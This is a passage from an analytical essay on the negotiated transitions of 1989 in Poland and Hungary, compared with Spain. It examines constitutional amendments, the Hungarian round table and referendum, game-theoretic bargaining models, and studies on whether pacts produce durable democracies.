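A few unelected people did, however, settle the main points in private. The vote on 4 June was more than a formality, because voters rejected the coalition's leaders and upset both sides' calculations. But they never got to vote on whether 299 seats should be reserved. The decree of 12 June is much better evidence for the critics than anything said at Magdalenka, because it followed an agreement between the two leaderships to restore seats that voters had used their one opportunity to refuse the coalition.

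Bronisław Geremek, one of Solidarity's chief negotiators, defended the talks by arguing that the economy was breaking down so fast that "we could wake up in Poland's ruins". Waiting for the communists to fail completely might have brought the opposition full power later, but over a wrecked country. This is a strong reply to the claim that negotiating was wrong, but it does less to justify keeping the bargain after June, when everyone could see that the government was weak.

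Critics who say that Solidarity should have held out for more have the benefit of hindsight. Garlicki and Garlicka point out that in April 1989 most Poles expected a long cohabitation with the old regime, and only a few sensed that communism would collapse across Eastern Europe within nine months. Soviet troops were still stationed in Poland, and no communist government in the region had yet given up power. The Polish election was one of the reasons others soon did, so these critics are relying partly on events that Solidarity's agreement helped to cause.

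The bargain did have lasting drawbacks. Wałęsa himself agreed that the Round Table made it harder to vet officials for their past, and Mazowiecki's promise to draw a "thick line" under that past caused further resentment. Parliament also elected Jaruzelski president, although his side had lost almost every openly contested seat, and this kept the man who had imposed martial law as head of state for seventeen months.

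## Hungary 1989: a new constitution in the form of an amendment

In April 1989 Poland's negotiators changed only the parts of their constitution that had to change for the coming election. Hungary's opposition intended to change even less that summer, but by October it had helped to replace almost the entire Hungarian constitution. The opposition was weaker than Solidarity. It had no leader whom most Hungarians could name, and its members disagreed on many issues.

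The government was already drafting a constitution. Arato and Miklósi describe three proposals that the Ministry of Justice drew up between November 1988 and May 1989. The proposal sent to parliament in March copied the plans then being discussed in Warsaw. Under it, the parties would divide the seats in advance, a strong president would head the executive, and a free election would wait until 1995. The May version dropped the division of seats, but the president would still have controlled foreign policy, the army and states of emergency. Parliament could have enacted any of these drafts by the normal amendment procedure. Legal continuity would then have produced a half-authoritarian constitution, so the opposition first had to prevent that.

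### The opposition forms its own round table

Three new organisations mattered most. The Hungarian Democratic Forum (MDF) grew out of a circle of nationally minded writers who had mostly stayed within the limits of official publishing. The Alliance of Free Democrats (SZDSZ) came from the dissidents who had produced illegal magazines, and the Alliance of Young Democrats (Fidesz) came from student associations. Several parties from before the communist takeover had also re-formed, including the Smallholders and the Social Democrats.

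In February 1989 the ruling Hungarian Socialist Workers' Party announced "bilateral and multilateral" discussions about new ways of exercising power. Its opponents had reason to worry about the bilateral ones, because the party could make a deal with the weakest opposition groups and then hold an early election with their approval. According to *The Roundtable Talks of 1989* (Bozóki 2000), speakers at a huge demonstration in Budapest on 15 March called on the opposition to unite for this reason. On 22 March eight organisations formed the Opposition Round Table. A league of independent trade unions attended as an observer.

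Each member could veto any decision, which kept the group together but limited what it could ask for. The members disagreed about what a new constitution should contain, and they doubted that unelected people should write one. They therefore wanted to negotiate only the conditions for a free election, which meant an electoral law and an end to the ruling party's advantages in money and organisation. They wanted to leave the rest to the elected parliament.

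### A table with three sides

The ruling party resisted negotiating with a united opposition until early June. In return for agreeing, it insisted on adding a third side to the talks: seven organisations close to the party, including the official trade unions, the women's council and the Patriotic People's Front. The opposition accepted them on condition that every decision needed the consent of all three sides, so that the party and its allies could not outvote it. István Kukorelli, who spoke for the third side, joked at the opening that the round table had turned out rather square. He also asked the others not to question one another's legitimacy, since the legitimacy of every side was debatable.

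The National Round Table opened on 13 June 1989, though sources differ on the date, and Arato and Miklósi give July in one passage and June in another. The ground rules, available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Agreement about the Commencement of Substantial Political Negotiations* (1989), scheduled the opening session for 13 June, and the Los Angeles Times reported the plan two days beforehand. The National Security Archive's *Opening Full Session of the National Roundtable Negotiations June 13, 1989* (1999) contains excerpts from a transcript of the video recording. Some of the confusion may come from the preparations, because the ground rules date from 10 June and the committees were set up only at the second meeting, on 21 June.

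Some reformers suggested that the opposition should negotiate with the government instead of the party. According to Bozóki, the opposition refused because the constitution still called the party the leading force in society, and it wanted to negotiate with whoever really held power. An agreement that did not bind the party would have been worth little in June 1989, although former ministers later claimed that everything would have gone more smoothly with the government.

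The ground rules stated that the negotiations did not themselves "exercise functions of constitutional law" and that legislation could not come before political agreement. The party made the second promise on behalf of parliament, which had not signed anything.

Only the full sessions were open to the press. The substantive negotiations took place in two closed committees, one for politics and one for the economy, each with six subcommittees. Bozóki counts 573 participants, whereas *Regime Change in Hungary* (Romsics 2014) gives 1,302 representatives and experts. Lawyers dominated the political subcommittees. Bozóki also found that nine out of ten participants had not engaged in even moderate opposition before 1989.

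### What they agreed, and why two parties would not sign

Imre Kónya, a lawyer, spoke for the whole opposition at the opening session. He said that the opposition did not want to share power with the rulers over the people's heads, and that voters should choose a parliament before any other national election, including one for president.

Three days later about 250,000 people, including reform communists, attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister of the 1956 revolution, whom the regime had executed in 1958. After that, in the view of Arato and Miklósi, the government could no longer impose its own constitution, and the talks went well until late July.

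Then opposition candidates won three by-elections, and the party began to expect defeat in a free parliamentary election. It announced that it would not give up its workplace organisations, publish accounts of its property or dissolve the Workers' Guard, its armed volunteer force. It also wanted voters to choose a president before a parliament. The party was unpopular, but it hoped that electing Imre Pozsgay, a popular member, as president would improve its chances in the parliamentary election.

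This demand drew the opposition into writing a constitution. It could not negotiate about when to elect a president without also discussing the president's powers, and those depended on the powers of parliament and the government. The negotiators had already begun to discuss a constitutional court and an ombudsman. By September they had agreed on a parliamentary system, a list of fundamental rights, a mixed electoral system and free elections without reserved seats.

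József Antall of the MDF arranged the compromise on the presidency. Parliament would normally elect a president with limited powers, but the voters would elect the first one if the presidential election came before the parliamentary election. A separate law was to ensure that order.

Most of the opposition signed the final agreement on 18 September. The SZDSZ and Fidesz refused because the ruling party was weakening and they saw no reason to concede the presidency to it. They were also dissatisfied with the terms on workplace organisations, the ruling party's property and the Workers' Guard. Either could have vetoed the agreement under the Opposition Round Table's rules, but that would have put everything else in it at risk. They let the others sign and called for a referendum on the four disputed points.

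People have since speculated about a secret bargain between Antall and Pozsgay, modelled on Michnik's "your president, our prime minister". Arato and Miklósi think there is some evidence for it, but prefer Antall's explanation that he was still unsure whether the Soviet Union would intervene. Whatever Antall's motive, the dissenters were being consistent, because the concession contradicted what Kónya had said in June on behalf of all of them.

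### Act XXXI of 1989

The ruling party dissolved itself in early October, and its reformers founded the Hungarian Socialist Party in its place. Parliament voted on the constitutional amendment on 18 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary's Parliament* (1989) reported 333 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The 1949 constitution required only a two-thirds majority for an amendment, with no referendum or second vote. Parliament had 380 members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary Becomes a Democracy*, so 254 votes were enough even if absent members counted against the bill.

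Act XXXI of 1989 was formally an amendment to Act XX of 1949, the Stalinist constitution. It made 94 changes, which the justice minister, Kálmán Kulcsár, said affected 90 per cent of the old text. These were some of the main ones:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Form of state | A people's republic in which all power belonged to the workers | A republic with the values of both "bourgeois democracy" and "democratic socialism" |
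| Parties | The Marxist-Leninist party was the leading force in society | Citizens could form parties freely, and no party could hold power exclusively |
| Head of state | A Presidential Council of 21 members, which could legislate by decree | A president with limited powers |
| Economy | State ownership and central planning | A market economy, with equal protection for public and private property |
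| Control of legislation | No court that could annul a law | A Constitutional Court |

The abolition of the Presidential Council was an important change because the council had been able to issue decrees in place of parliament. Szabó (2022), in *The Constitutional Development of Hungary After 1918*, estimates that parliament had passed only 10 to 20 per cent of Hungary's legislation under the old system. The drafters based the weak presidency on a 1946 law from Hungary's short democratic period after the war, and the chapter on rights largely on the first fourteen articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The rights chapter caused no dispute, although a few months earlier the same subjects had led to fierce arguments over ordinary laws on assembly, association and strikes.

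The amendment took effect on 23 October, the anniversary of the 1956 revolution. Mátyás Szűrös, the speaker of parliament and now acting president, proclaimed the republic to a crowd outside the building.

The preamble made the text provisional until Hungary adopted a new constitution. The stated purpose, quoted in Halmai (1998), *The reform of constitutional law in Hungary after the transition*, was to promote a peaceful transition to the rule of law, with a multiparty system, parliamentary democracy and a "social market economy". Kulcsár also called the text transitional, and said that the coming election would not be legal without it.

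### The Constitutional Court

Some of the hardest bargaining was over the new court. The ruling party had planned one before the talks began, and in March parliament had angered the opposition by approving an outline of it. Under that outline, the court could only have suspended an unconstitutional law, parliament could have overruled it, and only high officials and large groups of deputies could have brought cases.

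At first the opposition did not want a constitutional court before the election at all. In its view a court needed a legitimate constitution to protect, and might otherwise end up preserving a bad one. It changed its mind once the negotiators had written something worth protecting, but made four demands:

1. The court could annul laws, and parliament could overrule it only by amending the constitution.
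2. Anyone could challenge a law, whether or not it affected them personally.
3. The new parliament would elect some of the judges, and the two sides would have to agree on those chosen earlier.
4. Former officials of the Ministry of Justice could not become judges.

The opposition got the first three. It dropped the fourth, and the deputy minister who had negotiated over the court became one of its judges. The court opened on 1 January 1990 under László Sólyom, who had signed the ground rules on the MDF's behalf in June.

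The resulting court had more power than Germany's, but two-thirds of parliament could change the constitution at will. That majority could override an unwelcome judgment by amending the constitution, or take away the court's powers altogether. Arato and Miklósi find it odd that nobody proposed a stricter amendment rule, especially as the Socialists and the smaller parties needed protection against a landslide. The negotiators did not expect any party to win two-thirds of the seats, though they could have foreseen that a coalition might. The opposition also felt that an unelected group had no right to bind an elected parliament.

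### What the old parliament changed

The Polish Sejm had voted for what the Round Table sent it. Hungary's parliament passed most of what the negotiators sent it, but made several changes they had not agreed to.

The largest concerned the electoral law. The Round Table had agreed on 152 seats for individual districts, 152 for county lists and 70 for a national list, which would partly compensate parties for votes that won no seats elsewhere. The deputies demanded many more district seats. They got 176 in total and cut the national list to 58. The Los Angeles Times' *Hungary to Be Proclaimed Republic on Revolt Anniversary* (1989) gives the vote on 20 October as 286 to 20, with 24 abstentions.

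The deputies also rewrote the protection of fundamental rights so that the state could limit them for the sake of public order, security, health or morality, and they added a right to social security. The ruling party's drafters had introduced a two-thirds majority requirement for certain ordinary laws, and the deputies extended it to every law that regulated fundamental rights or duties. This covered so many laws that later governments would have found it hard to govern.

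The opposition had assumed that the party leadership would pressure deputies to vote as agreed, as it usually did. In the June ground rules, each side had promised to help enforce the agreements "by every possible political means". But the party had dissolved itself eleven days before the vote on the constitution, and many deputies represented individual districts where people knew them. Arato and Miklósi also consider a more suspicious explanation, that the former communists used parliament's supposed independence to win back what they had conceded. They do not decide between the two explanations, and the electoral law is consistent with both, because the party had originally asked for more district seats.

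If self-interest was the motive, the deputies misjudged it badly. In the election of 1990 the Socialists won exactly one district seat.

These changes were awkward for the opposition but legal, and the negotiators had no legal means of holding the deputies to the agreement. The changes did not affect the main points, which were free elections, open competition between parties and a government responsible to parliament. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary Opens Way to Free Elections*, the deputies also voted by 320 to none, with 2 abstentions, to end their own term on 16 March 1990.

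### The referendum of 26 November

The SZDSZ and Fidesz could ask for a referendum because the old parliament had passed a law on popular petitions earlier in 1989. They needed 100,000 signatures and collected more than 200,000 in about three weeks. Voters decided the referendum on 26 November, the date the government had tentatively set for the presidential election.

Three of the four questions concerned the party's property, its workplace organisations and the Workers' Guard, which parliament had already voted to disband in October. The dissenters won all three easily. The fourth, which they won by only about 6,000 votes, was whether to postpone the presidential election until after the parliamentary one. Most Hungarians probably wanted to elect their president directly. Putting the question alongside three popular ones helped the dissenters, and their opponents complained that this was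 a trick.

The vote ended Pozsgay's chance of becoming president before the parliamentary election. Early in 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that the referendum had decided only when the president would be elected, not how. Arato and Miklósi think the court was arguably wrong, since those who had asked for the referendum cared at least as much about the method as about the timing. After the ruling, the old parliament amended the constitution again so that voters would elect the president after the parliamentary election. Zoltán Király, the deputy who proposed this, was himself a candidate. The new parliament restored election by parliament within months and chose Árpád Göncz, a founding member of the SZDSZ.

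### A "rule of law revolution"

Hungarians usually call these events *rendszerváltás*, a change of system. Széky (2019), in *No bloody revolution*, points out that they avoid the word "revolution" because no crowd in the streets brought down the government. Antall, who became prime minister in 1990, used to tell supporters who complained about the old elite's influence that they should have made a revolution.

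Hungarian lawyers called the transition a "rule of law revolution", an idea close to Kis's "coordinated transition". The new state was as different from the old one as if there had been a revolution, but it was bound by law from its first day, including the laws it inherited. The new rulers were therefore never free to punish enemies or take their property without legal authority. The most disputed consequence came in 1992, when the Constitutional Court refused to let parliament reopen prosecutions for old political crimes.

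One objection is that the old regime had no rule of law to continue. Szabó describes a state that stood above its own laws. A 1950 decree that threatened the death penalty for some kinds of border crossing never appeared in the official gazette, but courts used it to pass death sentences. The police's manual of conduct became public only in January 1990. Arato and Miklósi accept that legal continuity in Hungary rested on a fiction, but think it was a valuable one.

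Legal continuity requires less than the rule of law, however, and Hungary's parliament did follow its amendment rule. In the autumn of 1989 both sides also began to obey the written rules even when this was to their disadvantage. The Socialists accepted a defeat by 6,000 votes in a country of ten million without trying to manipulate the count. The opposition accepted an electoral law that differed from the one it had negotiated. A few years earlier, the party leadership would have settled both matters by issuing instructions. This conduct is better evidence for the "rule of law revolution" than the amendment itself, because the communist constitution had also contained rules that looked good on paper.

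### Arato's theory of constitution-making in stages

Hungary is also one of the main cases behind Arato's theory of "postsovereign" constitution-making, in which no single body may claim to speak for the whole people. In the version he sets out with Miklósi, a country goes through these stages:

1. A round table includes as many political forces as possible and agrees on an interim constitution by consensus.
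2. The old parliament enacts it under the old amendment rule.
3. Voters elect a new assembly under the interim constitution.
4. The assembly writes the permanent constitution, within limits that the interim one has set.

The theory is meant to show how a country without democracy can begin building one democratically. At the first stage nobody has a mandate from voters, so a broad agreement has to stand in for one. Neither the old regime nor a revolutionary government can impose a constitution alone. The stages also let politicians learn from experience. Guarantees that reassure the old rulers at the start may make a country hard to govern later, and the permanent constitution can leave them out.

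Hungary went through the first three stages and dropped some of the early guarantees without writing a permanent constitution. After the 1990 election, the MDF led a coalition that lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Its leaders met in secret with those of the SZDSZ, the largest opposition party. They agreed to reduce the laws requiring a two-thirds majority to a list of twenty, and to make it harder for parliament to bring down a government. The SZDSZ won agreement that parliament would elect the president and that Göncz would be the first. The new parliament passed this pact as Act XL of 1990 and removed the limits on rights that the previous parliament had added.

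The pact improved the constitution, but it weakens Hungary as evidence for the theory. In South Africa, the later case that Arato and Miklósi admire most, an elected assembly removed the early power-sharing rules when it wrote the permanent constitution. In Hungary, the leaders of two parties that had together won less than half of the vote removed such rules in private. Arato and Miklósi admit that Hungary is an incomplete example. Arato was not a neutral observer, since he occasionally advised the SZDSZ on constitutional matters and later submitted proposals to a parliamentary drafting committee.

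A harder problem for the theory is that it relies on the negotiators at the first stage to ensure that the last stage happens. Hungary's negotiators declared their text provisional because they had no mandate, but they set no deadline or procedure for replacing it. Negotiators who feel least entitled to bind their successors are also unlikely to make them write a permanent constitution.

### The missing vote and the missing constitution

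Hungarians never voted on the constitutional text of 1989, whereas Spaniards voted on their new constitution in 1978 and Poles on theirs in 1997. Hungary's referendum in November 1989 dealt with four related points of dispute, and most people had little chance to follow how the rest was negotiated. Television carried one short weekly opinion programme about the negotiations. Széky writes that the public had only a vague idea of what the talks were about until the very end.

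Bozóki objects to calling this purely a game among elites, citing the demonstrations, Nagy's reburial and the 200,000 signatures. These show that many people supported the opposition and wanted free elections, but not that they supported the constitution the negotiators wrote, which hardly anyone outside the talks had seen.

Many liberals later thought the lack of publicity had been useful, because public pressure might have produced the strong, directly elected president they feared. Arato and Miklósi answer that the text could have been drafted in private and still put to a referendum, which need not have changed its contents. But they concede that there was a good reason not to hold one in 1989, because it would have made the text look permanent when its drafters wanted to replace it.

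The better time for a vote was 1990, when the MDF, the SZDSZ and Fidesz held more than 70 per cent of the seats in the new parliament and agreed on the essentials of a parliamentary republic. But the MDF and the SZDSZ had just fought a bitter election campaign against each other, and by then every important step had left somebody resentful. The SZDSZ and Fidesz had not signed the September agreement, the MDF and the Socialists felt cheated by the referendum, and the pact annoyed everyone outside it. No party built its identity on having made the constitution, and the parties had never all supported it at the same time.

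The Constitutional Court filled part of the gap. In a 1990 judgment on the death penalty, Sólyom wrote that the court's decisions would form an "invisible constitution" standing above a text that politicians kept amending for short-term reasons. According to Halmai, he believed that the 1989 text and the court's case law together made a new constitution unnecessary. The case law made the patchwork constitution much more coherent legally, but it did nothing to give voters a part in it and made it depend heavily on nine-year appointments to one court. The judges who succeeded Sólyom and his colleagues were far more cautious.

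Politicians made one serious attempt at a permanent constitution. In 1994 the Socialists and the SZDSZ formed a coalition with more than 70 per cent of the seats, enough to write one by themselves, but they chose to share the work. Four-fifths of the deputies approved a special procedure that gave each of the six parties in parliament four seats on the drafting committee. The committee could adopt a provision only if five of the six parties agreed. Otherwise the 1989 wording would stay.

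The SZDSZ, the MDF and Fidesz voted for the committee's draft in parliament. The Smallholders and the Christian Democrats did not, but the coalition could have passed it without them. The draft fell short of two-thirds because a number of Socialist deputies, including most of the party's ministers, voted against it, even though their own colleague had steered it through the committee. Nobody had involved the public, so those who voted it down had little to fear from voters. Attempts to rescue the draft had failed by 1997.

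The provisional constitution therefore remained in force for more than twenty years, until the Fundamental Law of 2011 replaced it. While it was still in force, Arato and Miklósi warned that it combined an easy amendment rule with an electoral law that gave large parties a much larger share of seats than of votes. In 1990 the MDF won 43 per cent of the seats with 25 per cent of the list vote. The last communist parliament had made that imbalance worse by insisting on more district seats.

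## Why the old institutions consented, and how negotiated transitions turned out

The parliaments in Madrid, Warsaw and Budapest could all have legally rejected the reforms. Their amendment rules do not explain why they approved them, because those rules had existed for years without producing democracy. Poland had the same two-thirds rule both in 1981, when its communists used martial law against Solidarity, and in 1989, when they negotiated with it.

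### Comparing the causes

| | Spain 1976 | Poland 1989 | Hungary 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Inflation after a long boom | Deep crisis | Heavy foreign debt |
| Protest | Mass strikes | Two waves of strikes in 1988 | Demonstrations and Nagy's reburial |
| Split among the rulers | Government against hardliners in the Cortes | Jaruzelski against much of the Central Committee | Reform communists against the old guard |
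| Authority above the government | The king | Moscow | Moscow |
| What the old elite hoped to keep | Posts, and seats for some | Most of the Sejm and the presidency | The presidency |
| What the first election brought | Suárez won, but the Francoist right did badly | Defeat in almost every open contest | One district seat for the Socialists |

The economy's role in the old institutions' consent can easily be overstated. In Spain, Blakeley points to the great social and economic change under Franco, rather than a crisis, and to the lack of anyone who could inherit his personal authority. Failing economies gave the Polish and Hungarian governments a reason to seek partners, but they could have done so without offering an election.

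The scale of protest does not predict what the opposition got. Spain had millions of strikers in 1976, yet its opposition had almost no say in the Law for Political Reform. Hungary's opposition had far fewer followers than Solidarity but helped write most of a constitution. Timing seems to have mattered more. Verfassungsblog points out that the Poles signed their agreement in April 1989, when there was little sign that the Soviet system would collapse, whereas the Hungarians settled theirs in the autumn and had to concede much less. At the round tables in Berlin and Prague, the communists capitulated.

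All three regimes were divided, as are many dictatorships that survive, but in these three the reformers held the offices that decided what came to a vote. Spain's hardliners could speak against the bill, but Fernández-Miranda ran the chamber. In Poland, Jaruzelski got his way in the Central Committee by threatening to resign.

The Spanish crown and Soviet policy both affected whether hardliners could count on armed force. Spanish officers would probably not move against a king whom Franco had chosen. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968, and under the Brezhnev Doctrine Moscow claimed the right to do the same again. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, argues that both governments and oppositions in the region recalculated once they saw that the doctrine no longer applied.

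They saw this only gradually, and Antall was still unsure about it in September 1989. McFaul (2002) argues in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* that uncertainty about each side's strength encouraged the Poles to negotiate. There had been no recent free election or mass demonstration to reveal it, so Solidarity asked for little and the communists imagined they could win.

Formal guarantees protected the old elites less than they had hoped. Control of the army and police ministries probably protected Poland's communists more than their reserved seats did, and most of Spain's officials and officers kept their jobs without any formal guarantee.

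Most of these people overestimated their popularity, which is not surprising, because dictatorships usually ban whatever might show how popular they are. Suárez was an exception, because he expected to do well in an election and did. In Spain, misjudgement helps explain why members of the Cortes voted for the bill, but not why the government proposed it. In Poland, it largely explains the government's own decision.

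### Bargaining models

In *Transitions to democracy*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Democracy and the Market*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski describes the problem as how to reach democracy without provoking either the people who have the guns or the people who control the economy. His model divides the regime into hardliners and reformers, and the opposition into moderates and radicals. The moderates, unlike the radicals, would give the old elite some protection in return for democracy.

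Democracy by agreement requires reformers and moderates to choose each other over their usual allies. Reformers who expect to lose everything in a free election are better off with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do. They change sides only if they have enough support to compete for power, or if the moderates can protect them in some other way. The moderates would prefer a democracy without guarantees for the reformers, so they have to convince the reformers that they will not push for one. Solidarity's leaders did this when they helped Jaruzelski become president, though it did them some harm.

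Hermansson reduces Przeworski's argument to a game between two players, the regime and the opposition, who each choose to compromise or to confront. If both compromise, the result is democracy. If only the regime confronts, the dictatorship continues. If only the opposition does, it takes over and sets up a dictatorship of its own. If both do, there is civil war. He considers four kinds of regime, which rank these results differently:

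| Type of regime | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militant | Its own dictatorship | Democracy | Civil war | The opposition's dictatorship |
| Bargaining | Its own dictatorship | Democracy | The opposition's dictatorship | Civil war |
| Moderate | Democracy | Its own dictatorship | Civil war | The opposition's dictatorship |
| Pacifistic | Democracy | Its own dictatorship | The opposition's dictatorship | Civil war |

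The opposition can be of the same four types. A militant or bargaining player on either side that expects the other to compromise does better by confronting it, since it then gets its first choice. Hermansson finds that if the game is played once, mutual compromise is stable only when both sides put democracy first. This is awkward for Przeworski, who wanted to know whether people who would rather rule alone could arrive at democracy as a second-best solution.

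Hermansson himself raises the objection that governments and oppositions meet more than once, so each can punish the other for breaking an agreement, which makes compromise easier to sustain. The Polish leaders dealt with each other continually from August 1988, and Codogni thinks that months of talks led them to treat each other more as partners than as enemies. One government negotiator said he had expected a match with two goals and found everyone shooting at the same one. But repeated dealings are less reassuring to a ruling party that may lose its power to punish anyone after the first free election.

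Colomer (1991), in *Transitions by Agreement*, distinguishes six groups, one for each possible ranking of continuity, reform and rupture, where others had seen only hardliners, softliners and opposition. Two Francoists who both want continuity may differ in their second choice. One may prefer reform to rupture, while the other prefers rupture because he expects the army to step in and reverse it. A reforming government can win over only the first.

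Colomer thinks a pact is possible when both sides would do worse by pursuing their own interests separately than by reaching an agreement. He describes three kinds of agreed transition: a reform settled within the ruling bloc, as in Spain in 1976; a controlled opening to the opposition, as in Poland; and a sudden collapse, as in Czechoslovakia. Hungary began as a controlled opening and was moving towards collapse by the time its parliament voted.

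These models treat "the reformers" as if they were one person. Przeworski's working paper *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* instead considers one member of the ruling bloc deciding whether to support liberalisation. If too few colleagues join him, the attempt fails and he is exposed, but once enough support it, he is better off joining them. Sánchez-Cuenca's explanation of the November vote in the Cortes follows the same logic. Przeworski also suggests that hardliners and radicals take little notice of risk, while softliners and moderates try to avoid it. If so, the people most likely to reach an agreement are also the most easily deterred by risk.

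Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist who edited a 1996 book comparing the round tables, was more interested in how the negotiations worked. He distinguished arguing, in which people appeal to reasons that anyone might accept, from bargaining, in which they rely on threats and promises. Negotiators usually do both, but their threats depend on resources outside the room, such as troops or crowds.

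Elster also distinguished "upstream" constraints, which others place on constitution-makers beforehand, from "downstream" constraints, which come from whoever has to approve the result. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, apply the second term to referendums, because drafters who know what voters want will try to provide it. The old parliament was a downstream constraint on round-table negotiators, though a weak one in Poland. Hungary's negotiators assumed their parliament would be equally weak, but they were wrong about the electoral law.

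### When rulers prefer reform to repression

An example with invented numbers shows how several of these causes work together. Suppose reform is worth 4 to the rulers, successful repression 6 and failed repression 0. If repression succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 6*p*. The rulers repress only if 6*p* is greater than 4, so the chance of success has to exceed two-thirds.

Now suppose that repression works nine times in ten if the soldiers obey, and never if they refuse. Rulers who are certain that the soldiers will obey expect a 90 per cent chance of success. If they think there is only a 70 per cent chance of obedience, the chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, and they choose reform. They would be indifferent between repression and reform at about a 74 per cent chance of obedience.

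| What the rulers believe | Value of reform | Value of repression | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers are certain to obey | 4 | 5.4 | Repress |
| 70% chance that soldiers obey | 4 | 3.78 | Reform |
| The same, but the rulers expect to lose the election badly | 2 | 3.78 | Repress |
| 85% chance that soldiers obey | 4 | 4.59 | Repress |
| The same, but the opposition guarantees the rulers seats | 5 | 4.59 | Reform |

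In the second row, the soldiers would probably have obeyed an order, but the rulers never gave one. They chose reform because they were not sure enough that the soldiers would obey. If the enforcers had been certain to obey, whether they were soldiers or AI systems, the case would belong in the first row.

The third row fits Poland well. If the communists had known in February 1989 how the June election would go, they might never have agreed to it. They could still have used force afterwards, but the result had also shown soldiers and police how little support the government had, which must have made them less certain to obey.

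The outcome also depends on how bad failed repression would be for the rulers. If they expect to be shot, so that failure is worth −3 instead of 0, the threshold rises from two-thirds to seven-ninths. The illustration is also weak because it treats the rulers as coldly calculating. Some may not want to kill people even if it would work, which would make successful repression worth less than 6 to them.

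China's leaders chose repression instead. On the night before Poland's election of 4 June 1989, the Chinese army shot its way towards Tiananmen Square, where students had been demanding political reform. One army commander, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing and was imprisoned, but this did not stop the repression because the leadership had other commanders, whose units carried out the order.

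Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator, faced the same choice in December 1989 and misjudged it. His forces fired on demonstrators in Timișoara, but within a week the army had changed sides. Soldiers shot him and his wife on Christmas Day after a brief trial.

### Do pacts produce better democracies?

According to Munck and Leff, a negotiated transition might affect the democracy that follows by shaping the pattern of competition between elites, the rules they write during the transition, and how willing the important players are to accept those rules. Scholars in the 1980s were generally optimistic about pacts. They argued that two evenly matched sides, each unsure of winning, would agree on checks and balances to protect whichever of them lost.

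Critics later accused this school of being too fond of compromise. In *Democratization Revisited*, Przeworski recalled why its members had favored it: "We were concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing". By that standard, all three transitions did well. The evidence is mixed on whether pacts also produce a more durable or more liberal democracy.

McFaul compared twenty-eight post-communist states. He measured the balance of power between the communists and their opponents by the elections for each country's transitional parliament, mostly held between 1989 and 1992. If either side won more than 60 per cent, he counted it as dominant, and otherwise he counted the two as balanced. He then took each country's rating for 2000 from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties.

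| Dominant side in the early elections | Democracy in 2000 | Partial democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the old regime | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| The old regime | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three-quarters of the countries where the opposition dominated were democracies in 2000, compared with two of the nine where power was balanced. This is almost the reverse of what the theory of pacts predicted. McFaul concludes that democracy came from democrats who were strong enough to impose it. Evenly matched sides might compromise, but they might also fight because each believed it could win. He explains the exceptions by territorial disputes and by how close a country was to the West.

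Poland and Hungary are in the top row of the table. McFaul admits that they look like classic pacts at first glance, but argues that none of the concessions lasted once elections had shown who was stronger. That is broadly right, though the quota still left Solidarity dependent on communist votes when it amended the constitution in December 1989. The concessions had also already helped persuade the communists to hold an election. Because McFaul classifies countries by the election result, he groups regimes that negotiated an election and lost it with regimes that their opponents simply overpowered.

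His measure of power also partly depends on the outcome. The opposition can win 60 per cent only if the vote is reasonably free, so countries in the top row had already gone some way towards democracy.

McFaul's finding counts against pacts, but not necessarily against legal continuity. He sees no element of a pact in Czechoslovakia, yet its communist-era parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution in November 1989 and elected the dissident Václav Havel president a month later. The old institutions there took these legal steps because they had lost, and they got little in return.

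Accounts also differ on whether Spain's transition counts as a pact. ConstitutionNet's *Spain* (2019) says that moderate reformers and opposition elites formed an alliance and agreed to call elections, whereas *Institutional suicide and elite coordination* (2019) credits the regime's elites with driving the transition. Suárez did not negotiate the Law for Political Reform with the opposition, so a study that counts Spain as a successful pact gives too much credit to the later talks on the Constitution.

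Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's later quantitative study, *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021), finds that new constitutions tend to improve liberal democracy when political elites with different bases of support have agreed on them. The study compares changes in countries with and without such an agreement, over up to ten years before and after each constitution, according to its *Online Appendix*. The benefit is probably larger in the short term, because the agreement holds only while the opposition is strong enough to defend it.

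The 2018 version of the study, which explains the coding, covers 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015. It counts a drafting body as plural if at least two independent parties or groups sat on it and at least two of them had to agree. Seventy-one constitutions (54 per cent) met this test, but only 44 (34 per cent) preserved legal continuity. The study treats legal continuity as one sign of cooperation between elites, alongside plural drafting and checks by independent institutions. Nineteen of the 71 plural cases had neither legal continuity nor such checks, so evidence in favour of plural agreement is not necessarily evidence in favour of legal continuity.

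The study also doesn't really cover the votes of 1976 and 1989. It counts a constitution as new only if its drafters said they were replacing the old one, not amending it. Poland's April amendment would not qualify by that rule, and neither would Hungary's Act XXXI of 1989, although it changed almost everything. The study does use Spain's 1978 constitution as a model of elite cooperation and Poland's 1997 constitution as an example of legal continuity, but both came from elected parliaments after the old regime had gone. Negretto's *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy* makes the same kind of claim only for agreements between elected representatives, which a round table's members were not.

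Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi reached a different conclusion in *Constituents before Assembly* (2017). In their data on constitutions made between 1974 and 2014, democracy improved more when citizens took part in the process, especially at the start, than when elites bargained among themselves. If this pattern applies to Poland and Hungary, the secrecy at Magdalenka and in the Hungarian committees may have limited their democratic gains.

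Negretto had endorsed their book for its publisher, but he and Sánchez Talanquer strongly criticize its coding. The opening stage of a constitution-making process counts as "popular" if it had systematic input from civil society, strong transparency or a freely elected drafting assembly. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution qualifies because voters had elected the assembly, although ordinary citizens took no direct part in the drafting. The criticism is convincing, because an elected assembly consists largely of party politicians. The two studies disagree partly because one treats such an assembly as participation by citizens and the other as representation by elites.

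### The selection problem

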